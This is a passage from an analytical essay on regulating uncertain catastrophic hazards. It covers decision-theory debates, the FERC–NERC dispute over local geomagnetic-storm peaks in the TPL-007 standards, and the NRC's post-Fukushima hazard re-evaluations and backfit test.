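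Nordhaus, an economist who built some of the best-known models of climate costs, replied that the theorem holds only when fat tails are combined with strong risk aversion (Nordhaus 2010). It therefore doesn't make standard analysis useless for every uncertain hazard. Weitzman partly agrees, writing that analysts must decide case by case how far the theorem applies, and that it loses its force if prior knowledge limits the total damage. To the technical objection that one can always cut off the tail and make the infinity disappear, he replies that the answer then depends on where one cuts.

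His comparisons show how the case-by-case test works. For asteroids, data on orbits and past collisions show that the probability of a large impact is very low. For genetically modified crops there is less direct data, but evolution gives a theoretical reason to doubt that an artificial plant would overrun wild ones, which have already survived an enormous number of mutations. For climate change he found no comparable limit. From 22 studies published by the mid-2000s, plus an allowance for gases released by thawing soils, he put the chance of an eventual warming above 20°C at about 1%. He called such estimates "unbelievably crude", and they are unsuitable as a current forecast. But the distinction between hazards that data or theory can limit and those that neither can does not depend on these figures. For the second kind, a low central estimate gives little reassurance.

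The potential loss from a regional blackout or a single dam failure is large but limited, so the theorem gives a regulator little reason to reject an assessment-only tier. The theorem matters more for hazards that threaten everything at once. Weitzman counts "runaway computer systems" among about half a dozen such hazards, though he thought them less pressing than climate change. He would put the burden of proof for these hazards on whoever leaves the tail out of the calculation. An organisation that wanted to stop at assessment would have to explain why the worst outcomes don't dominate the decision.

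Even then, the theorem doesn't determine when to act. Weitzman notes that greenhouse gases can accumulate irreversibly while governments wait, but that governments can also irreversibly spend huge sums on technology they turn out not to need. Society may learn more as the climate warms, but the lags are so long that it may learn too late. An organisation that defends delay because it might learn more has to show that it will learn in time to act.

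### Precaution without probabilities

Some decision theorists think a regulator shouldn't calculate a threshold like 24%, because nobody can justify assigning a probability to the severe model. Economists use the term Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, for situations where people can list the possible outcomes but can't say how likely each one is. The traditional alternative is the maximin rule, under which the decision-maker chooses the option with the least bad worst case.

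For Eastmere, the worst case is a loss of $10 billion without the equipment and $2.2 billion with it, including the purchase price, so maximin favours buying it. But maximin would favour buying it at any price below $8 billion, however far-fetched the severe model was. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, whose work Sunstein discusses, avoids this result by limiting the rule to realistic threats and adding three conditions from John Rawls: there are no reliable probabilities, the worst outcome is unacceptable, and the decision-maker cares little about what they give up by taking the precaution.

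The third condition matters most, and Sunstein thinks it rarely holds. If a dollar would remove a possible catastrophe, everyone would agree to spend it. Disputes arise because precautions are usually expensive and bring risks of their own. For example, he doubts that anyone has a sound basis for assigning a probability to horrific harm from AI over the next 50 years, but he also thinks that eliminating its worst cases would sacrifice "extraordinary gains". He adds that two older applications of the rule, to nuclear power and genetically modified crops, now look badly out of date.

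Sunstein accepts maximin in some circumstances. He defends it against the common charge that it assumes infinite risk aversion, since that charge presupposes the probabilities that are missing. His earlier article *Maximin* (2020) lists conditions that make the rule attractive, including that the worst cases are very bad and not improbable. In that case, ordinary cost-benefit analysis may already favour eliminating them. In the 2024 essay, he asks regulators to weigh how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives against how much they would lose by avoiding it, and he argues that they can often do this without knowing the probabilities.

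He also suggests breakeven analysis, which fits the two-tier problem well. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, an agency can adopt it without knowing which figure is right. Eastmere's case is harder because the $200 million cost falls between the low and high benefit estimates of $8 million and $800 million. But the regulator may still be able to put rough bounds on the probability that the severe model is right. An immediate mandate breaks even when that probability is about 24%. Its expected benefits are therefore less than its cost if the experts can agree only on a range of 2% to 15%, and greater if they agree on 30% to 70%. A study is most useful when the range includes 24%, because the bounds don't settle whether the mandate is justified. Sunstein believes that regulators can usually establish some bounds, and that complete ignorance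 is rare.

International law contains a milder form of precaution. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason for postponing "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible environmental damage. At a 10% belief in the severe model, Eastmere's equipment isn't cost-effective, so a similar rule for power grids would allow Eastmere to stop at assessment rather than buy it. Eastmere still couldn't refuse a cheap measure just because its models disagree. Suppose it could spend $5 million on spare parts and repair crews that would cut the damage by a tenth. This would avert an expected $11 million in damage, so the spending would be justified even before a study was finished. R10 doesn't distinguish between cheap and expensive measures, but a drafter could require measures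 like this one immediately and leave only the expensive ones to the organisation's discretion.

### Rules with a planned revision

An assessment-only tier is easier to defend if it is a stage in a longer process. McCray and colleagues call it "planned adaptation" when a regulator commits in advance to reconsider a rule from scratch and someone makes a systematic effort to gather new evidence for that review. They examined 32 reported US initiatives to revise old rules, mostly in health, safety and the environment, and found only five with both features.

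Some of the other programmes had changed rules without learning anything new, while others had learned something but left their rules unchanged. The US highway safety agency, for example, actively evaluated its past rules and published a series of reports, but its staff knew of no case in which the agency had used one to adjust a rule. An assessment-only tier can easily have the same problem, producing competent studies that no one is responsible for acting on.

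The most developed example of planned adaptation is the US system of air-quality standards. Since 1980, the law has required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review the science behind each standard every five years. Agency scientists summarise the evidence on a pollutant, an outside committee checks the summary, and policy officials then decide whether to recommend a new standard. For airborne particles, Congress also paid for a ten-year research programme to address gaps in the evidence that mattered for the coming reviews. The early standard covered all suspended particles, including visible black smoke. When studies linked the harm more closely to small particles, the EPA shifted its standard first to those under 10 micrometres across, and later to those under 2.5. This was a large correction to the model of the hazard. If the EPA had treated its first standard as final, it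 could have kept limiting all suspended particles together instead of targeting the small ones.

A review date needs a reliable means of enforcement. The EPA repeatedly missed the five-year deadline and began several reviews only after opponents sued and courts ordered it to proceed. McCray and colleagues suggest that five years may be too short for the science. That is plausible, but an agency or company that would rather not know the answer could use the same argument as an excuse for delay.

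A regulator can name an event that triggers the review instead of setting a date for it. The National Transportation Safety Board, for example, keeps teams ready to investigate every civil aviation accident, and it also examines near misses. It has issued well over 10,000 recommendations for all forms of transport, and the responsible authorities had carried out more than 80% of them when McCray and colleagues wrote. Accidents make good triggers when they are frequent enough to learn from and small enough to survive. For a catastrophe that might happen only once, the regulator would have to use near misses, smaller events of the same kind, or a study result that raises belief in the severe model above the threshold.

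A sunset clause ends a rule on a fixed date unless the regulator renews it. In a two-tier obligation, its effect depends on which rule expires. If the freedom to decline expires, and Eastmere must buy the equipment after five years unless a study has confirmed the mild model, the company gains a strong reason to study the hazard. It still bears only a tenth of the damage, but a perfect study now has a 90% chance of sparing it a $200 million purchase. The $5 million study is therefore worth about $174 million to the company, and any delay in finishing it risks triggering the mandate.

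That clause has two drawbacks. If the study fails despite a good-faith effort, Eastmere must buy equipment that, at a 10% belief, costs society more than it is worth. The company also gains a strong interest in a reassuring result. A softer version would require the regulator to make a new, reasoned decision on the expiry date but leave the outcome open. FERC's research timetable for geomagnetic storms took this general approach, tying a future decision to required research.

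Independence is important when assessors have an interest in a reassuring result. McCray and colleagues found that in all five successful programmes, the people who assessed the evidence worked separately from the people who decided whether to change the rule. Congress made the aviation investigators fully independent in 1975, after cargo doors failed in flight on some DC-10 airliners and critics claimed that the manufacturer, the aviation regulator and the White House had resisted the investigators' advice. Under R10, by contrast, the same planner runs the study and decides whether to act on it.

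Five programmes are too few to prove that planned adaptation produces better rules than the alternatives, and McCray and colleagues call their survey preliminary. They also explain why planned adaptation is rare. Agencies worry about looking indecisive and about enforcing a rule that they may soon withdraw, and they have little money for reopening old decisions. Companies may prefer a bad but stable rule to a better one that keeps changing. In the cases McCray and colleagues studied, the push for planned adaptation came from outside the agency, often from Congress. Interest has spread since then. *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2018), the report of a conference held by the International Risk Governance Council, covers natural hazards, self-driving cars, synthetic biology and precision medicine.

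Funding is another obstacle. US nutrition standards were reviewed about every five years until the programme lost its core funding, after which reviews became irregular. In 2006, the US Institute of Medicine suggested reviewing each new drug after five years on the market, with a public-private partnership to raise money for the necessary studies, so that manufacturers might pay for part of them. For a utility such as Eastmere, the equivalent would be a levy on every company that faces the same storm. Each would pay a fraction of the $5 million, and an independent body could run one study for all of them.

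## Why did the US energy regulator reject assessment alone for local geomagnetic storms?

In 2018, FERC rejected the assessment-only part of NERC's proposed rules for solar storms. NERC had proposed that utilities simulate a severe storm over a wide area and fix any weakness they found. For the stronger peaks that such a storm can produce locally, utilities would only have to evaluate possible actions. NERC argued that nobody understood the local peaks well enough to justify requiring more. This dispute was therefore about a poorly understood hazard, whereas NERC later argued for leniency in TPL-008-1 on the grounds of low probability. In *Geomagnetic Disturbance Reliability Standard* (2018), better known as Order No. 851, FERC answered NERC's arguments and told it to require utilities to fix their weaknesses to local peaks too.

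### How a solar storm reaches a transformer

A geomagnetic storm begins when the sun ejects charged particles, which take 17 to 96 hours to reach the Earth. They disturb the Earth's magnetic field, and this change produces an electric field along the ground, measured in volts per kilometre (V/km). The electric field drives current through any long conductor. The transformers at the two ends of a high-voltage line are usually connected to the ground, so current can flow up through one transformer, along the line and down through the other.

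The grid's ordinary current reverses direction many times a second, but the storm's current changes over seconds or minutes, so it affects a transformer almost as direct current would. It magnetises the iron core so strongly in one direction that the core saturates during part of every cycle. The transformer then develops hot spots, distorts the ordinary current and draws much more reactive power, which the grid needs to maintain its voltage. The distortion can also make protective devices disconnect equipment that was supporting the voltage. If this happens at many transformers together, the voltage may collapse and black out a region.

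Suppose a 200-kilometre line runs parallel to an electric field of 8 V/km, which puts 1,600 volts across the line. If the whole path through the line, the transformers and the ground has a resistance of 5 ohms, 320 amperes will flow, or about 107 amperes in each of the line's three phases. At 12 V/km, each phase would carry 160 amperes. The 5-ohm resistance is invented, and real planners solve for thousands of lines at once. But the current in each line still rises in proportion to the field if the rest of the network stays the same.

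The field along a line is generally stronger nearer the magnetic poles and over rock that conducts electricity poorly. The relevant rock extends hundreds of kilometres down, so planners have to rely on a model of it.

### The wide storm and the local peak

FERC first ordered NERC to write rules for solar storms in 2013, in Order No. 779. It wanted operating procedures, followed by a standard requiring utilities to assess their grids against a benchmark storm and plan to prevent any cascading failure, instability or separation they found it could cause. Utilities could not limit their plans to considering procedures and staff training. FERC's examples of stronger measures included devices that block the storm's currents and tougher specifications for new equipment.

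NERC answered the second demand with TPL-007-1, which FERC approved in *Reliability Standard for Transmission System Planned Performance for Geomagnetic Disturbance Events* (2016), or Order No. 830. The standard's benchmark event is the most severe storm that NERC's drafters expected in 100 years. They estimated it from magnetic readings taken in northern Europe between 1993 and 2013, a record with less than a one in five chance of containing a 1-in-100-year storm. They averaged the readings within squares about 500 kilometres wide and arrived at a peak of 8 V/km for a place at 60 degrees geomagnetic latitude with Quebec's geology. Planners elsewhere multiply this figure by a latitude factor between 0.1 and 1.0 and a geology factor between 0.21 and 1.17, so the local benchmark can range from about 0.2 to 9.4 V/km.

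The drafters averaged readings across stations because they were worried about voltage collapse, which depends on the currents across a whole region. Using a single station's peak would have made the regional storm look worse than it was. But averaging also hides that peak from a utility whose critical transformer is underneath it.

A 2012 paper estimated the peak at 20 V/km by extending the historical data by eye. Los Alamos National Laboratory applied a statistical method to each of eight European stations and got estimates from 8.4 to 16.6 V/km, with a mean of 13.2. FERC accepted NERC's 8 V/km for the benchmark but ordered it to stop relying solely on averages. FERC did not choose a figure for the local peaks, and it warned that a planner who applied the highest peak to an entire planning area might overestimate the danger.

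NERC responded in January 2018 with TPL-007-2, which added a second, "supplemental" event that uses readings from individual stations and includes a five-minute burst of up to 12 V/km.

| | Benchmark event | Supplemental event |
|---|---|---|
| Reference peak | 8 V/km | 12 V/km |
| Basis | Readings averaged over squares about 500 km wide | Readings from individual stations |
| Current at which a transformer needs a heating study | 75 amperes per phase | 85 amperes per phase |
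| Duty under TPL-007-2 | Corrective action plan if the grid fails its performance requirements | Evaluation of possible actions if the simulation shows cascading |

The amperage thresholds determine only which transformers need a study. If a local peak covered a whole line, a transformer that carried 60 amperes per phase in the benchmark event would carry 90 in the supplemental one, and its owner would have to study it because of the second event alone. The Foundation for Resilient Societies, a campaign group, wanted binding plans for any transformer that carried more than 15 amperes, but FERC kept NERC's thresholds and left the matter to further research.

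The last row of the table started the dispute. FERC published its objections in May 2018, in a proposal also called *Geomagnetic Disturbance Reliability Standard* (2018), and invited comments. It said it had clearly intended its 2016 order to make utilities mitigate the local peaks as well as identify them. That was a natural reading of the order, but perhaps not the only one. When FERC first raised the idea in 2015, it suggested that utilities could assess both an averaged and an unaveraged storm and use engineering judgement to choose a level of mitigation between the two. It said they would not always have to protect against the higher figure.

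### Whether utilities were already protected

NERC told FERC that R8.3, its requirement to evaluate possible actions, was "not merely advisory". NERC expected the evaluations to lead to new hardware, better operating procedures or faster recovery. FERC agreed that utilities would have to consider such measures, but pointed out that a utility could study a local peak, conclude that mitigation was necessary, and still have no obligation to carry it out.

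FERC's reply would hold however good the models were, because better data would make a utility's conclusion more reliable without requiring the utility to act on it. A narrower rule could have fixed this by requiring utilities to take whatever measures they judged necessary, but it would also have given them a reason never to judge any necessary.

NERC also pointed to an existing standard, EOP-010-1, which requires transmission operators to have procedures for solar storms. FERC replied that the standard does not apply to planners or the owners of power stations, and that it requires no further action when procedures are not enough. For example, an operator can comply with the standard even if a transformer needs replacing and nobody replaces it.

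Finally, NERC expected that fixes for the benchmark event would also give substantial protection against local peaks. This is plausible, since a device that blocks the current a storm induces works however wide the storm is. FERC accepted that this would happen in some cases. But if a grid passed the benchmark assessment and failed the supplemental one, its owner would have no benchmark fix to rely on, because the benchmark assessment would not have called for any.

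The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs many of the hydroelectric dams in the western United States, supported a mandate. It argued that identifying these weaknesses was "not a cost-effective use of resources unless accompanied by activities to mitigate" them. Its support is more persuasive because it might have to pay to protect its own equipment. Its argument fits the earlier example of Eastmere Power, where a study that nobody acted on was worse than no study. But the argument is too strong as a general claim, because grid operators could have used the results to prepare for a storm even if the utility built nothing.

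FERC could also have used the results. The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal power supplier in the north-west, suggested that NERC send FERC periodic reports on the supplemental event and possible ways to mitigate it. These reports would have helped FERC judge the costs and benefits of a mandate before imposing one. FERC ordered the mandate without discussing this proposal separately.

### Whether a mandate was premature

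NERC was fairly confident about how strong the local peaks could be. Its figure of 12 V/km was above the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for a 100-year storm. NERC was much less sure how large an area a peak could cover, because the few peaks that scientists had observed gave "only general insight" into this.

The width of the local peak considerably affects the current in a line. In the earlier example of a 200-kilometre line, the electric field is 12 V/km inside the peak and 8 V/km outside it. If the peak covers 50 kilometres of the line, the current is about 13% higher than in the benchmark event. If it covers the whole line, the current is 50% higher. The effect on a whole region's voltage varies even more with width, since a wide peak raises the current in many lines at once.

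FERC answered that planners could run the simulation with several widths. Under the standard, they could apply the peak to all or part of their area, or combine the two events. NERC objected that the models already contained uncertain figures for ground conductivity, substation earthing resistance and transformer heating, and that adding another variable might not make the results more accurate.

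Trying several widths can show whether the true width matters, although NERC was right that it cannot show what the true width is. A grid that survives with the peak applied everywhere needs no further protection against it, and a grid that fails with even the narrowest plausible peak needs a fix. If a grid fails only when the peak is wide, the decision depends on the unknown true width. FERC left the choice of width to the planner, so a planner who did not want to pay for a fix could choose a narrow width. The mandate therefore preserved some of the discretion that FERC objected to in R8.3.

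FERC also argued that the benchmark event was no better founded than the local one. The paper NERC cited to support its 500-kilometre squares described the choice of area as "subjective", and NERC had used the same statistical method and basic waveform for both events. FERC saw "no basis, technical or otherwise" for requiring corrective action plans for one event but not the other.

The record from 2016 supports FERC on this point. Los Alamos had found that NERC's latitude factors for the most severe storms were too low by a factor of up to two or three at some latitudes, although only nine storms in the Los Alamos data were that severe. An error of that size would matter more than the difference between 8 and 12 V/km. NERC had also found that it had plotted transformer temperatures incorrectly in a paper supporting its 75-ampere threshold. It corrected the graph and kept the threshold. So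 the tier that mandated action also dealt with a hazard that was estimated with low confidence.

But if the two events are equally uncertain, a regulator could just as consistently have required only assessment for both. FERC had a separate reason to require more, having written in 2016 that the potential threat to the grid warranted action while research continued. Its case for requiring mitigation rests on that judgement about the stakes, and the comparison with the benchmark only extends the case to local peaks.

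#### Untested tools and cautious planners

NERC said that planners had hardly used the commercial software for modelling local peaks, and that nobody had compared the different programs to see whether they gave consistent results. FERC found this unsurprising, since no rule yet required anyone to model local peaks. It added that NERC had not claimed the tools could not do the job. The utilities' trade associations complained that the process was still largely manual and that building accurate models of a whole system would take a long time.

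The tools were still untested, even though FERC had explained why. FERC also didn't need to require mitigation to get planners to use them, because TPL-007-2 already required every planner to assess the supplemental event. FERC's answer is therefore a good argument for requiring assessments, but a weak one for requiring mitigation.

NERC also worried that planners would be too cautious. It predicted that many, lacking a reliable way to model a localized peak, would apply 12 V/km to their entire area. The supplemental event would then replace the benchmark in practice, and utilities might pay for protection against a storm that could not happen. FERC replied, correctly, that the standard did not require planners to do this. But NERC was predicting what planners would do, and FERC itself had warned in 2016 that the method could overestimate the danger.

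A planning engineer who fears an auditor's criticism may choose the wide peak because it is easy to defend, while a company that would have to pay for new transformers has a reason to choose a narrow one. NERC based its prediction on its drafters' long experience of system planning, but neither side had data from utilities that had faced the choice.

#### Research, cost and the older standard

Much of the argument about timing concerned a research plan that FERC had ordered in 2016. The plan covered the width of local peaks, the benchmark's averaging area, the latitude factors, ground conductivity and transformer heating. FERC asked for tests with averaging squares of 100 and 200 kilometres. It also told NERC to collect and publish measurements from magnetic observatories and from current monitors on transformers, so that researchers could compare the models with real storms.

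NERC wanted to finish the research before deciding what the standard should require, and it cautioned that research often takes longer than planned. The technical report on local peaks was due in the last quarter of 2019, and NERC expected to send its own report to FERC around the middle of 2020. The revised standard was due by July 2020. FERC concluded that the scientists would finish in time and could share results with the drafters during the research.

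Several utilities also objected that local peaks were improbable and unlikely to affect a wide area, so the costs of protection could exceed the benefits. FERC did not respond with its own estimate. It calculated only paperwork costs, about $630,000 a year for the whole industry under TPL-007-2. It therefore never tried to establish whether the hazard was great enough to make the fixes worth their cost.

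NERC's last argument was that R8.3 copied the treatment of extreme events in TPL-001, the general planning standard, which FERC had already approved. FERC rejected the analogy in its May proposal because it had ordered NERC in 2016 to address the local peaks of solar storms, but had not ordered NERC to do anything more about extreme events when it approved that version of TPL-001. This distinction is legal and does not depend on how well either kind of event is understood. It helps to explain how FERC could approve another assessment-only tier in TPL-008-1 without contradicting Order No. 851, since its order for heat and cold had left that choice to NERC.

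### The mandate and the evidence since

NERC began redrafting in February 2019. An intermediate version, TPL-007-3, added an option for Canada and changed nothing for US utilities. Industry voters approved TPL-007-4 in November 2019 with 78.95% in favour. According to NERC's *Petition of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation for Approval* (2020), the new version replaces R8.3 with a requirement, R11, that closely matches the one for the benchmark event.

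A utility now has a year after its supplemental assessment to write a corrective action plan. It then has two years to carry out measures that need no new hardware and four years for those that do. R11 also covers more cases than R8.3, which applied only if the simulation showed cascading. It applies whenever the grid fails its performance requirements for the supplemental event. But the utility still chooses the remedy, which can be an operating procedure or a scheme to reduce demand. This flexibility limits the loss if the model is wrong, because abandoning a procedure costs much less than abandoning a transformer.

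FERC also made the deadlines harder to extend. TPL-007-2 had let utilities postpone fixes without permission because of circumstances beyond their control. FERC was concerned that utilities could abuse this to put off mitigation, so TPL-007-4 requires them to apply for an extension first. FERC ordered NERC to report how often utilities missed their deadlines and why.

The research was not finished before the vote. NERC later told FERC that work under the plan had continued through the rest of 2019 and into 2020. NERC's warning about delay was therefore reasonable, but the consequences were limited because R11 does not fix the width of a local peak. Planners can use better estimates without waiting for a new standard.

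Scientists already had good evidence that local peaks were real. Ngwira (2015) published maps of the electric field calculated for 29 October 2003, during one of the strongest storms of recent decades. One map shows nearly uniform extreme fields and another shows an extreme peak at a single station, Narsarsuaq in Greenland, so the same day produced both patterns that NERC's two events represent. EPRI, a research institute funded by the electricity industry, set out plans in *Furthering the Research of GMD Impact on BPS* (2018) to define the local peaks better by combining ground and space measurements.

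NERC's plan called for studying 10 to 20 such events, which is enough to describe a typical peak but not to rule out an unusually wide one. For example, if researchers examined 20 peaks and found none wider than 300 kilometres, up to 14% of all peaks could still be wider, at the 95% confidence level and assuming the 20 were a random sample. Peaks during a 1-in-100-year storm may also differ from those in the weaker storms that instruments have recorded. Even a successful study would therefore have left some of the uncertainty that NERC wanted to resolve before accepting a mandate.

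The modelling tools still needed work in 2022, when PNNL, a US government laboratory, was reviewing the available software for the Department of Energy and identifying gaps that researchers needed to fill. This supports NERC's description of the tools as immature, but it does not show that they were too poor to use, which is what FERC had asked NERC to demonstrate.

Errors in the models can exaggerate the benefits of a fix or hide the need for one. EnerNex, an engineering consultancy, studied one grid and found that the usual assumptions about transformers greatly overstated how much reactive power they would draw in a storm. With more detailed models, it did not expect the grid to collapse at the field strengths in the standard. The study was made under the first version of TPL-007 and is weak evidence about other grids or local peaks, but it is an example of a better model making an expensive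 fix look less necessary. NERC feared that a hasty mandate would overlook this outcome.

Public evidence about the corrective action plans is scarce. A utility must send its plan to neighbouring planners and to the body that coordinates reliability in its region, and it must respond to their comments. In Texas, each transmission company and power-station owner develops the plans for its own facilities with the state's grid operator, according to Texas RE's *Transmission System Planned Performance For Geomagnetic Disturbance Events*. TPL-007-4 does not require utilities to publish anything, so outsiders can't easily count how many must make fixes, or how many must do so only because of the supplemental event.

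The storm of May 2024 was the strongest in about two decades, and it caused no major blackout in North America. That is mildly reassuring about storms of that size, but it does not show whether the grid could withstand a much rarer storm with an extreme peak over a vulnerable transformer. The mandate also had little to do with the outcome. Under the standard's timetable, the first corrective action plans were due only at the start of 2024, and a utility that finished its plan on the last permitted day has until the start of 2028 to install new hardware. The storm is most useful for testing the models, because researchers can compare the currents that the software predicts with those that the monitors recorded. However, a good match at ordinary field strengths would not show how wide an extreme peak can be.

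The mandate remains in place. A 2026 federal notice proposed extending the paperwork requirements for TPL-007-4 unchanged, according to PolicyRisk's *Power Grid Braces for Solar Storms in Routine Data Extension*. PJM's *TPL-007-4* (2026), a presentation to the region's utilities, scheduled a data request for the second quarter of 2026, for studies based on models of the 2030 grid.

None of this settles the dispute between NERC and FERC. The later evidence supports NERC's view that the science and the software were immature, but FERC's main objection was that a utility could find a serious weakness and choose not to fix it, which better science would not have changed. To judge whether the mandate was worth imposing, one would need to know how many grids pass the benchmark test but fail the supplemental one. If very few do, the mandate has cost little beyond the studies, because hardly any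 utilities have to fix anything. If many do, requiring assessment alone would have let utilities leave a large weakness unfixed, but the mandate could also have made them spend heavily on the basis of a width that nobody had established.

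## What happened when US nuclear plants had to re-evaluate floods and earthquakes?

Soon after FERC ordered utilities to fix their vulnerabilities to local solar-storm peaks, another US regulator decided not to require similar fixes. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors, had told every plant to recalculate its flood and earthquake hazards. Most plants found that at least one possible flood exceeded what they were designed to withstand. NRC staff drafted a rule that would have required plants to protect their emergency equipment against the recalculated hazards, but in January 2019 the commissioners voted 3–2 to remove this requirement. Many plants made changes anyway, as they had after an earlier round of studies.

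### The plant examinations of the 1990s

In November 1988, the NRC began the Individual Plant Examination (IPE), which asked every company with a reactor licence to look for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident, meaning one that badly damages the reactor core. In June 1991, it added the Individual Plant Examination of External Events (IPEEE), which covered earthquakes, fires inside the plant, high winds, floods and accidents at nearby facilities.

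*Generic Letter 88-20, Supplement No. 1* (Partlow, 1989) notes that the NRC made the 1988 request under section 50.54(f) of its regulations. This section lets the NRC demand information from a company to decide whether to modify, suspend or revoke a licence. The company has to answer, but it doesn't have to change its plant unless the NRC separately orders it to.

Camp, Dingman and colleagues, in *Core Damage Frequency (Reactor Design) Perspectives Based on IPE Results*, reviewed 75 of the resulting reports, which covered 108 reactors. The NRC had asked companies to report "vulnerabilities" without defining the word, so each company used its own definition. According to *Perspectives on plant vulnerabilities & other plant and containment improvements* (1996), companies reported vulnerabilities at only 20% of plants, but most identified improvements for problems they hadn't called vulnerabilities,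 so the 20% figure is a poor guide to how many plants had something worth fixing. A company might have expected an order to remove any vulnerability it reported, but it kept control of the timing and cost of improvements it volunteered.

*Core damage frequency observations and insights of LWRs based on the IPEs* reports that companies made and proposed numerous improvements that affected the estimated chance of core damage. Proposals are weaker evidence than finished modifications, since companies may later drop them. For external events, NRC's *Perspectives Gained From the Individual Plant Examination of External Events (IPEEE) Program* lists the improvements that companies made. Those for earthquakes included changes to hardware and structures, new procedures and training, and better maintenance and housekeeping. NRC reviewers checked whether each company's method could find vulnerabilities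 and cost-effective fixes, but they did not try to verify the results. The programme is good evidence that owners acted on their own studies, but much weaker evidence that they found the right problems.

The NRC could also require changes at existing plants under its backfit rule. In January 1989, its staff recommended a hardened vent for boiling-water reactors with a "Mark I" containment, the structure that surrounds the reactor and holds in radioactive material. The vent is a strong pipe that can release pressure during an accident. Owners installed it voluntarily or because the NRC invoked the rule. The NRC left other recommended changes, such as a backup water supply and better emergency procedures, for each owner to consider in its IPE. The damaged reactors at Fukushima also had Mark I containments. Although the NRC had pushed harder for the vent than for the other changes, in 2013 it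 still had to order US owners to provide vents that would work under severe accident conditions.

### Orders for equipment and questions about hazards

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake and a tsunami disabled most of the electrical power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, where the tsunami was probably more than 14 metres high. That July, an NRC task force concluded that US plants posed no imminent risk, but it made 12 recommendations. In December, Congress passed a law that also required plants to re-evaluate their external hazards, according to NRC's *50.54(f) information request*.

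The NRC responded in March 2012 by ordering improvements that it thought every plant needed and issuing mandatory information requests where the need for improvement depended on the site. One order required plants to be able to cool the reactor core and spent fuel and protect the containment indefinitely without their permanently installed sources of alternating current. Another required reliable water-level gauges in spent fuel pools. To comply with the first order, companies bought portable generators, pumps and hoses, which the industry calls FLEX equipment.

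The NRC sent the information requests, again under section 50.54(f), to 104 operating reactors and a few others under construction or returning to service. Companies had to recalculate their flood and earthquake hazards with the methods the NRC used to review new plants. If a hazard exceeded the design basis, they had to report any interim measures they had taken or planned, and some had to do a fuller assessment. NRC staff would then decide whether to order changes.

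R10 lacks this last step and leaves the decision to the grid planner. But the new figures did not revise the design basis, so a company could learn that its plant faced a larger flood than its designers had assumed and still comply with its licence.

Ordering the portable equipment first was a sensible way to deal with hazards that could not be estimated with confidence. A generator can restore power whether a flood, an earthquake or something unforeseen has cut it off, so the NRC did not need an accurate hazard model to know it would be useful. The NRC justified the order partly by the uncertainty about extreme external events. However, the equipment has to survive the event, so someone still has to estimate how high a flood could reach in order to store the pumps above it.

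### What the re-evaluations found

Of the 58 sites covered by NRC's *Treatment of Reevaluated Flood Hazard Information* (2019), the re-evaluated floods all fell within the design basis at only six. According to NRC's *Post Fukushima Flooding and Seismic Hazard Reevaluation Status* (2021), companies eventually completed shorter "focused evaluations" for 45 sites and full "integrated assessments" for another six, which suggests that nearly nine in ten sites had at least one initial result above the design basis. The floods included storm surges, overflowing rivers and very heavy rain on the site itself.

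The NRC's *Treatment of Reevaluated Seismic Hazard Information* (2019) covers earthquake re-evaluations at 59 sites. At 38 of them, the new hazard estimate exceeded the old one at frequencies of 1 to 10 hertz, the range that matters most for structures. World Nuclear News' *NRC updates earthquake risk analysis schedule* reported that the NRC first listed 33 sites for an in-depth analysis of earthquake risk. The NRC then found that fewer plants needed one, and companies completed 15. In the meantime, companies at 34 sites did a quicker check on whether certain key cooling equipment could withstand shaking of up to twice the strength assumed in the plant's design.

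A plant whose re-evaluated hazard exceeds its design basis could still withstand that hazard, because plants usually have some spare strength. NRC staff concluded that the spent fuel pools at all 38 sites would hold their water in the re-evaluated earthquake. The methods for new plants are also deliberately cautious, because a designer can add a margin cheaply before construction, so in March 2015 the commissioners told staff to let companies show that a weakness mattered less under more realistic assumptions.

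This was reasonable, but it could bias the results. If only the plants with alarming figures get a second, more realistic analysis, the process will correct many estimates that are too high and few that are too low. The commissioners also asked staff to identify where the methods were not cautious enough, which would reduce the bias if staff looked equally hard for both kinds of error.

### The requirement that the commissioners removed

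The NRC proposed its rule in November 2015, and its staff sent the finished version to the commissioners in December 2016 (McCree 2016, *Draft Final Rule*). That version would have made the 2012 orders permanent and general. It would also have required each plant's emergency strategy to work under its re-evaluated flood and earthquake hazards, and added requirements for staffing, communications, training and drills.

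Suppose a plant's designers assumed a flood 5 metres deep, and the company's re-evaluation gives 6 metres. Under the draft rule, the company would have had to keep its portable pumps usable in a 6-metre flood, perhaps by moving them uphill or changing its strategy. Under the final rule, section 50.155 of the regulations, it has to provide "reasonable protection" only against the design-basis flood of 5 metres. Pumps stored at 5.2 metres comply, even though the flood in the company's own re-evaluation would submerge them.

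The commissioners' cuts greatly reduced the estimated cost. The staff's draft of the NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* put the one-time cost to the industry and the NRC at about $128 million, mostly for dealing with the re-evaluated hazards, plus $1.2 million a year. The final version (2019) had an estimated one-time cost of $7.2 million, or about $110,000 per site. Those figures imply about 65 sites, so the draft would have cost roughly $2 million per site.

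The commissioners voted along party lines, according to Exchange Monitor's *Divided NRC Approves Post Fukushima Nuclear Safety Rule*. Chairman Kristine Svinicki, Annie Caputo and David Wright formed the Republican majority, and Jeff Baran and Stephen Burns dissented. In *Commissioners Disagree on Final Rulemaking in Response to Fukushima Accident* (2019), the law firm Morgan Lewis called the result somewhat surprising and attributed it to a renewed emphasis on backfit analysis.

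### The backfit test

A backfit is a change to an existing plant, or to the way a company runs it, that results from a new or altered NRC requirement. The backfit rule protects companies from a regulator that keeps changing its mind after they have built a plant. The test works as follows:

1. The NRC asks whether the proposal would impose anything new on existing plants. If it wouldn't, the backfit rule doesn't apply.
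2. It asks whether the change is necessary for "adequate protection" of the public, the legal minimum, or to make a plant comply with requirements it already has. If so, the NRC can impose the change without showing that the benefits justify the cost.
3. If neither exception applies, it asks whether the change would bring a substantial increase in overall protection. A small improvement fails here, however cheap it is.
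4. It asks whether the increase in protection justifies the direct and indirect costs. The NRC can impose the change only if it does.

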